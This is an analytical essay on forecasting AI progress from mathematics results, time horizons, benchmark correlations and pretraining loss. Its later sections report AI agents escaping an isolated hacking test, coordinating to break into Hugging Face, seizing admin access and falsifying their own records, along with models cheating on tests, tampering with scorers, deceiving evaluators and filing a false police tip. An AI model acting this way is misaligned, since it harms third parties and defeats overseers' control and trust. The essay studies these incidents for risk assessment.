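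Some tasks that agents fail don't need to be done. A researcher with ten promising ideas can give all of them to agents, keep the ones that work and drop the rest. Each success then takes 15 minutes ÷ 0.46, or about 33 minutes, of the researcher's attention, and the researcher gets through useful work five and a half times as fast. This works when the ideas are interchangeable and a small experiment can show which are good, but not when a company needs one particular piece of inference code.

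These two figures fit the estimate for Anthropic reasonably well. In Cotra's simple model, in which labour and experimental computing matter equally, raising the pace 1.8-fold with the same chips takes about 3.2 times as much labour. That falls between a researcher's gain from redoing every failure and the larger gain from dropping them all. This check is loose because the figures apply only to work that researchers can delegate, and the 46% comes from a different company. But it shows that one can explain a doubling without assuming that agents have long, reliable horizons.

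The two methods also measure different improvements. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train on and the easiest for AI to help with. Models could improve twice as fast at those tasks while making slower progress at messy work. Hong's results fit this pattern. Epoch tried six models on its staff's real tasks, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index.

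In this account, the speed-up depends on people. As agents take over more of the work that can be delegated, researchers spend a growing share of their day choosing tasks and recognising bad results, where agents did worst in Kirgis and colleagues' study. A forecaster who expects the pace to double again therefore needs evidence that agents are improving at this work, or that companies can manage with less of it.

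Anthropic could supply some of that evidence without revealing how it trains its models. Naam asks it to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has released. Success rates by length and type of task would show whether Anthropic's agents have much longer horizons than OpenAI's or its researchers are getting more out of agents that fail about as often.

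## Whether the two kinds of evidence rise together

A solved conjecture is better evidence that a model can do ordinary professional work if models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at long jobs. Researchers can check this by comparing the scores of dozens of AI models on dozens of benchmarks. Most of the scores rise and fall together, but partly for reasons that have little to do with a shared ability.

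### One factor behind many tests

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a common factor, *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology therefore refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. If companies built machines that passed a thousand tests using a separate program for each, a machine's skill at one test would not predict its skill at another.

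To look for such a factor in AI, researchers treat models like human test-takers. Krakauer's data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The method, *principal component analysis*, starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. If this component accounts for most of the differences in the table, one number describes each model fairly well. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for the largest share of the remaining differences.

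Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* compared its components with those from random tables of the same shape. It found one large component, a second that was borderline significant, and no others that stood out from noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at *agentic* tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, but bad at vision and apparently at mathematics. Epoch AI named this component after Anthropic's Claude models.

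This second component separates almost exactly the two abilities that a forecaster wants to compare. Because the method first removes differences in general capability, the component suggests that models of about the same general capability tended to be relatively stronger at either mathematics or agentic work. It does not mean that models better at mathematics were worse at agentic work overall.

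Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. If every benchmark depended equally on one common factor, and otherwise only on things specific to that benchmark, the correlation between benchmarks would equal the share of the variation between models that the factor explains. Under this simplifying assumption, the correlation of 0.68 implies that the common factor explains roughly two thirds of the variation.

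### One scale for all models

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) turns the common factor into a score. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, few of which cover both old and new models, since old models fail the hard tests and new ones get nearly everything right on the easy ones. The index links the benchmarks through models that took more than one of them. It assumes that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (c − d)))

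where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR's horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty.

Suppose *a* is 1 for two invented benchmarks, one easy and one hard. An old model scores 50% on the easy one. A middling model scores 90% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one, and a new model scores 90% on the hard one. In the formula, raising a score from 50% to 90% takes 2.2 units of capability. Each model is therefore 2.2 units above the one before it, which puts the new model 4.4 units above the old one even though they were never scored on the same benchmark.

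Epoch AI then rescales its scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On Epoch AI's list of leading models, GPT-5.4 Pro reached about 158.6 in March 2026. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

The index is useful for following progress over several years, but it cannot show whether ability in mathematics and ability in professional work rise together, because its formula gives each model a single capability value. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at office work could get the same score as a model that is mediocre at both. The index correlates strongly with nearly all of its benchmarks, but Epoch AI notes that this is expected, since the index is calculated from them.

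A comparison with METR's time horizons is more informative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, reports that single benchmarks fitted the horizons less well than the combined score did, with the median benchmark accounting for 62% of the variation in horizons (R² = 0.62). Some did better, but each of those had scores for at most 13 models with a METR horizon.

### The release-date problem

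Newer models are better at almost everything, so two scores can correlate strongly across several years of models even if one score doesn't predict the other among models released at the same time.

In the following invented example, four companies each release a model every year. The first number is the model's score in mathematics, and the second is its score on office work.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D |
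|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15, 10 | 15, 20 | 25, 10 | 25, 20 |
| 2025 | 45, 35 | 45, 45 | 55, 35 | 55, 45 |
| 2026 | 75, 60 | 75, 70 | 85, 60 | 85, 70 |

Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.95. But within any one year, a model's mathematics score doesn't help predict its office score. In 2026, for example, the two models with 85 in mathematics scored 60 and 70 on office work, and so did the two with 75. Subtracting each year's average from that year's scores removes the trend. The models are then five points above or below average on each test, in every combination, and the correlation falls to zero.

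A correlation across several years can even hide a trade-off. If only companies B and C existed, the model that was better at mathematics would be worse at office work every year, but the correlation across all three years would still be 0.90.

Epoch AI warns that, in its own data, correlations are higher between benchmarks that cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. It says this helps to explain the high correlations for METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, even though current models do differ. A forecaster comparing mathematics with long tasks would choose a pair close to this one.

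If one general ability had been improving since 2019 and raising every score, removing the trend by subtracting the yearly averages would also discard most of the evidence for it. Models released at the same time tend to be close in ability, so small measurement errors can hide a real relationship between their scores.

Which correlation to use depends on the forecast. Someone who wants to know whether the models of 2028 will be better at both mathematics and office work can use the correlation across models of all dates, provided that companies keep working on both. Someone who has just learned that one company's model proved a famous theorem needs the correlation among models released around the same time. If that model is two standard deviations better at mathematics than its contemporaries, a forecaster using Epoch AI's correlation of 0.68 should expect it to be about 1.4 standard deviations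 better at another kind of work. But Epoch AI's figure includes models of different ages, so the correlation among contemporaries is probably lower. If it is only 0.3, the expected advantage falls to 0.6 standard deviations.

### Horizons in different kinds of work

Models can also improve at two kinds of work at the same time while remaining far better at one. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original horizon study describes a follow-up that applied the same method to other fields. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. The same researcher estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

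A model that could do one-hour software tasks half the time would therefore have the same success rate on visual computer tasks that take only 36 to 90 seconds. Closing that gap takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If visual horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as software horizons have recently, they would reach today's software level in about 19 to 24 months. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, they would take three to four years.

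These figures date from around the end of 2025, and the levels have certainly risen since. They still show that mathematics and software are more closely related to each other than either is to work done through a graphical interface. Both consist mainly of text, and programs can check the results of both. The comparison gives decent support for taking mathematical success as a sign of long horizons in software, but not for extending that inference to an office job full of forms, charts and badly designed websites.

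### When progress sped up

If the same change speeds up progress in both mathematics and long tasks at the same time, that is better evidence of a link than the fact that both are improving. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for such changes in the ECI, METR's 50% horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and measured how well each curve predicted the later part.

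Progress on the first three measures had sped up. Two straight lines described the trend best overall, one for *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer, and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. WeirdML's scores fitted a single straight line. This may be because WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

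Progress in mathematics and on long software tasks accelerated at the same time, which suggests a shared cause. Epoch AI notes that companies have targeted both, which is one reason it is cautious about work that is harder to check. The three measures may also share a source of error. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If these tests separate strong models more sharply than the older tests did, steady progress can look like acceleration.

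Comparing companies helps with the release-date problem, because they did not all speed up together. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments begun that year, notes that the ECI scores of OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. The scores of Anthropic's models showed no acceleration then, but showed a similar one in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. This explanation competes with METR's guess that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

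The difference in timing also allows a test that nobody can run on the ECI, which merges all abilities into one number. If Anthropic's scores in both mathematics and professional work began rising faster in late 2025, while OpenAI's did not, a shared method would explain the change much better than the passage of time would.

### Text-prediction loss as a single measure

A different approach is to skip the benchmarks and use log-perplexity, Pachocki's measure of text prediction, which is also known as *pretraining loss*. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece. If the pieces that really came next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

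log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Lower numbers are better. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next piece. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76, which corresponds to 47%.

Pachocki wants developers to use the measure in shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits for loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Cotra and Denain calculated a pace for 2026 that is about seven times the earlier one. At that pace, going from 0.76 to that range takes about five to six months, compared with roughly three years at the earlier pace.

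Loss appeals to forecasters because they don't have to choose which skills to test. If it were the common factor behind mathematics and professional work, one curve would be enough to forecast both. But OpenAI's models are evidence against this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. During that time, OpenAI's models went from failing most long software tasks to completing many of them.

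Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the first of three objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he praised OpenAI for publishing its data and released Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The capability scores in these comparisons come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

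| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | About equal | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 better | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily evade the limit by making its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does appear in text, but it could be extremely capable. Kaplan also worries that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning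 environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov measured how much the first objection matters. He took 19 reasoning models whose internal numbers are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's ECI score from both its loss and its release date, which separates the two influences as in the invented example. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best models of this kind improved. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on loss would slow progress by at most about half.

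Ivanov also answered a worry about OpenAI's figures, which come from its own code. Recent models train more heavily on code, so their predictions might have improved only there. He calculated loss on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, and the three results agreed closely. This somewhat supports Pachocki's view that prediction is a broad ability, although Ivanov compared prediction with the ECI, not with professional work.

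In 2026, by contrast, loss began falling four to ten times as fast, depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, which Kinniment and colleagues use in their November report, changed pace at that time. On December 5 three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use longer written answers. If so, progress in that skill could raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat, as it did at OpenAI before 2026.

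The sudden fall in loss may also have an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Anthropic's curve fits this account fairly well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different texts, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

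Loss is therefore a poor substitute for a common factor, but unlike benchmarks, it helps separate gains due to better prediction from other gains. Half of the progress in Ivanov's data came from sources other than better prediction. If most of that half comes from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, it may improve mathematics more than office work, while gains from better prediction should spread more evenly. In that case, a new mathematical result is somewhat better evidence of wider improvement when it comes from a model with much lower loss than when it follows a round of training on proofs.

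### Too few famous problems

All of these correlations rest on tests that many models take under similar conditions. Famous open problems don't allow that comparison. One unreleased version of Claude, working with one expert, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and there is no record of how other models would have done with the same expert and budget. The test also can't be repeated on later models, because their training data may include the proof.

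The small number of models is a bigger obstacle to measuring the correlation than the number of problems. OpenAI's attempt at about 4,000 open problems in October gives a fairly precise success rate, but only for one company's procedure, and a correlation needs many models. Even the benchmark data are thin. Epoch AI compared only benchmarks that had at least five models in common. With 13 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.68 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.9. With five, the same correlation has an interval from −0.5 to almost 1, which is consistent with anything from a substantial trade-off between two abilities to a near-perfect link.

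## Which evidence bears on dangerous autonomy

Even a precise correlation between AI performance in mathematics and in office work would leave out much of what makes a system dangerous. Dangerous autonomy requires at least five abilities: planning over many steps, recovering from errors, using tools and computers, obtaining resources such as money and computing power, and coordinating with other agents. Whether a system with these abilities does harm also depends on how likely it is to exceed its instructions and on which networks, accounts and machines it can access.

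| Part | Does a solved theorem measure it? | Does a time horizon? | Does a workplace test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning over many steps | Partly, often with an expert's guidance | Yes, mostly in software | Yes |
| Recovering from errors | Partly, with a checker to point them out | Yes | Yes |
| Using tools and computers | Little | Yes, mostly for programming | Yes |
| Obtaining resources | No | No | No |
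| Coordinating with other agents | Only in teams that people set up | No | Hardly |
| Propensity to exceed instructions | No | No | Hardly |
| Access | No | No | No |

Long routine tasks measure planning, recovery from errors and tool use better than proofs in Lean do, because the agent has to notice its own mistakes, while Lean immediately rejects a false step. But none of these tests requires an agent to obtain resources, since the evaluators supply accounts and computing time.

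Workplace tests and horizon measurements lack evidence of propensity because their designers try to exclude impossible tasks. An agent given such a task can either admit defeat or look for a way around the obstacle, and looking for a way around it is the dangerous choice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent is given a piece of software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so the results would reflect the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

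OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents found previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service and used them to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. By July 19, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the break-in the first publicly verified case in which AI models compromised a third party's systems from start to finish on their own.

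OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack and divided up the work. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information. The investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the material. They warn that the AI was often unreliable, so some of their more detailed figures are approximate.

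The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their results. Evidently, an agent can carry out a complicated plan very competently even when achieving its goal would gain it nothing.

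OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were a small minority. But if each of 20,000 agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a message board, about 20 would do so, and the others would only have to find one. The typical agent's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to this kind of danger.

Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. Before it, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The earliest precursor in OpenAI's technical report occurred outside hacking tests, on May 8, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it had no permission to reach. It tried and failed to get around the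 restriction. Missing files are a common problem in offices, but designers of workplace tests take care to prevent it.

Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames people more than the agents' capabilities. OpenAI's account partly supports this. A team noticed agents using a message board and the internet in late May. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI also was not running its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

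Better oversight would probably have prevented the attack, but it would not have changed what the agents were inclined to do when they had the opportunity. Their inclinations also differed. Some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and left.

### What an observer could have expected in June

Mathematical results would have given an observer reason to expect some of the technical skill. OpenAI had announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in May, and a model that can search through many ideas for one that passes a test may also be good at finding a working attack. But these results gave no reason to expect that hundreds of agents would organise themselves without permission.

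The most famous results also came too late to warn forecasters of the break-in. The Jacobian counterexample appeared on July 19, the day a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The Riemann proof, Yudkowsky's warning sign, came four months after the break-in, though he had much greater dangers in mind.

Time horizons were more useful. *Can AI Go Rogue?*, SuanNi's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on agents at four AI companies, says the strongest agents had reached horizons of more than two working days on METR's tests. From this, an observer could have expected an agent to manage substantial parts of an intrusion, but might have doubted that it could sustain one for most of a week. The project lasted longer than any single agent's run because, when one run ended, other agents could continue from the work left on the message board.

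Some people in computer security expected less. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users of the best hacking models still had to direct them and check their work. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, said the models were a real advance but the public response went beyond the evidence about their use in the field. They were discussing what human attackers could do with a model. The events of July don't settle that question, but at least one serious attack turned out not to need human direction.

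Of the evidence considered here, METR's report bears most closely on dangerous autonomy. According to SuanNi, it found that agents could already start small unauthorised operations inside AI companies and exploit gaps in monitoring, though a thorough investigation would expose them. Daily AI Bites' *METR Study* quotes METR as expecting such operations to become substantially more robust within months. METR based this on how agents behaved and how well companies monitored them, as well as on what the agents could do.

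### Access without a break-in

Two of Anthropic's disclosures show how much depends on access. In July, the company announced that Claude models had compromised three organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but the test computers were online after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator, so the models did not have to escape from anything.

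The false instructions only partly excuse the models. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it had been reckless, meaning willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. These faults are separate from hacking ability, and a model with the same faults and more ability would do more damage.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites. One involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and comparatively weak model. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to July 18, when the model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the police tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained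 no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms. The tip was marked as spam and nobody investigated it. Filling in a form takes a few steps and no special skill, so a model with a low mathematics score or a short time horizon could still have done it. The incident is weak evidence about catastrophic harm because a model capable only of such simple tasks can be a nuisance wherever it has access, but could not have organised the attack on Hugging Face.

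Other models in the same disclosure exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed a website's restrictions on paid data. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This does not change the models' capabilities or tendencies.

### Hacking tests and general scores

A forecaster worried about AI hacking learns more from a test of hacking than from a general capability score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April, scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about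 three months ahead.

The same model looked less exceptional in general. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that it fit the overall trend given its size and the time that had passed, although the return to building larger models was itself a kind of break. He thought it had crossed a threshold in cybersecurity, which a forecaster who looked only at general scores could have missed.

Even within hacking, one number can combine different abilities. Most of Epoch AI's benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about, and Mythos was clearly much better at this than earlier models. Finding flaws is a separate skill. After Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the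 search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that the size of the gain depended on the test. Mythos continued the existing trend of improvement on single challenges but made a significant advance on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI reports that Mythos completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

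With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even at 30%, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts without attracting attention would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

Simulated networks are also easier targets than most real ones. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. The July break-in partly answers that question for a different model, because OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a working company with real defences. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

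Cheating can inflate the scores of hacking tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and inspected every record. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of the records from the benchmark Cybench, so cheating can be far more common than a first check finds. CAISI, the agency's AI centre, now uses an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating. A model that cheats is less skilled than its score suggests, but its readiness to break the rules is also a risk.

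### Cheating and ability

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

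The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, except those for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
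| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating does not consistently rise or fall with ability. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are both among the most capable public models, and neither has one of the highest cheating rates in this table, but Fable 5.2 cheated five times as often as Astra. The rates for Google's three models range from 8% to 63%. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that a developer's training and safeguards matter a great deal.

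A model's propensity can also change while its ability stays almost the same, and a theorem or a time horizon does not show such differences. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises its surroundings while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%, but they made four of the 22 models cheat more.

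Gray Swan's measure is a limited guide to danger because it counts how often agents cheat, not how much harm they do. A model that rarely cheats could still do something terrible when it does. Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this as the main difficulty in measuring propensity, and METR is considering highly realistic simulations but does not know whether they will work. Asking a model about its conduct is not a reliable alternative. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July. All five cheated, and most would not admit it. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that both companies' agents took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

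Small cheats may still be a warning of larger ones. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. OpenAI similarly found in its own records that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in, and that the training then rewarded it.

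### Dangers that tests of routine work would miss

An AI system that can solve problems no person has solved might also find a way to cause harm that nobody has thought to test for. If so, a forecaster who watches only routine work could miss the greatest danger. Hacking gives this argument some support. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Finding such flaws resembles solving an open problem, since experts have searched the same programs for years and a computer can quickly check whether an attack works. Proving a new theorem is therefore probably better evidence of hacking ability than of the ability to run an office.

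Tests with known solutions also give incomplete evidence about dangerous autonomy. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish the best models. The agents in July got onto the internet through flaws that nobody had reported, so a test limited to known flaws would have missed part of what they could do.

Solving open problems and carrying out the July break-in also both took persistence. To solve a famous conjecture, a model has to keep going after many approaches have failed, and OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of the break-in. A record of solved conjectures is therefore slight evidence about a model's propensities, as well as evidence of its ability. But persistence becomes dangerous when an agent also disregards limits, and work on a proof in Lean shows little about whether a model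 would do that, because the task imposes very few limits.

The incident surprised even one of its investigators, though not because the hacking was brilliant. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had been wrong about. She had underestimated how many agents there were and how much they messaged one another, and had wrongly assumed that they wanted to steal answers. She also had not expected them to make sacrifices for one another or to work so hard at falsifying their own records. They managed to falsify only about 7% of the records that the investigators examined.

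To look for this behaviour, an evaluator would have had to run many agents at once, give some of them impossible tasks and leave them a way to communicate, which is roughly what OpenAI did by accident. Neither a mathematical problem nor an ordinary workplace test would have revealed the behaviour.

Past incidents also provide evidence about combinations that no one designed a test for. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue begun before the July attack, now contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. The catalogue can include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so it is least complete for the agents that are best at hiding what they do.

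## How forecasts based on each kind of evidence have fared

Forecasters have mostly been wrong about mathematical milestones, nearly always by expecting them too late. They have predicted time horizons more accurately. But a predictable event isn't necessarily a good guide to anything else. Forecasters may learn much more about what comes next from a theorem that surprised everyone than from a benchmark score they predicted almost exactly.

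### Olympiad gold

In late 2021 the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about whether AI progress would come in jumps or more gradually. They looked for an event to which they assigned different odds, and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In a February 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded that he gave AI less than an 8% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced models that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

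Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had, which is a likelihood ratio of about two. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right about the overall course of AI should therefore have shifted only modestly toward Yudkowsky, from 50% to about 67%.

Other forecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting. The two groups were about equally accurate over 38 questions, but both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%.

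The medal did turn out to be a good sign for mathematics, since the unit distance counterexample followed ten months later. In the short run it was a poor predictor of progress in office work. Three months after the Olympiad, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The best score had reached 41% by November 2026, but this doesn't show that the medal predicted the rise, because when nearly every score is rising, any milestone will come before a rise in most other scores.

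### The Riemann hypothesis and the other Millennium problems

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can publish and update forecasts, the central estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was 2035 only days before Alpöge announced the proof, according to Häggström. It had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz points out that many users leave old forecasts in place, so users' actual expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still far from 2026. In October Terence Tao had suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, but Williams describes this as speculation, so it would be unfair to score it like a considered forecast.

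The Metaculus question asked when anyone would settle the hypothesis, with or without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a different proof, more than 900 pages long, without AI assistance. Masullo says the draft has many problems and is far from ready. If it had been finished and correct a month earlier, the forecasters would have been just as wrong, but their error would not have been evidence about AI.

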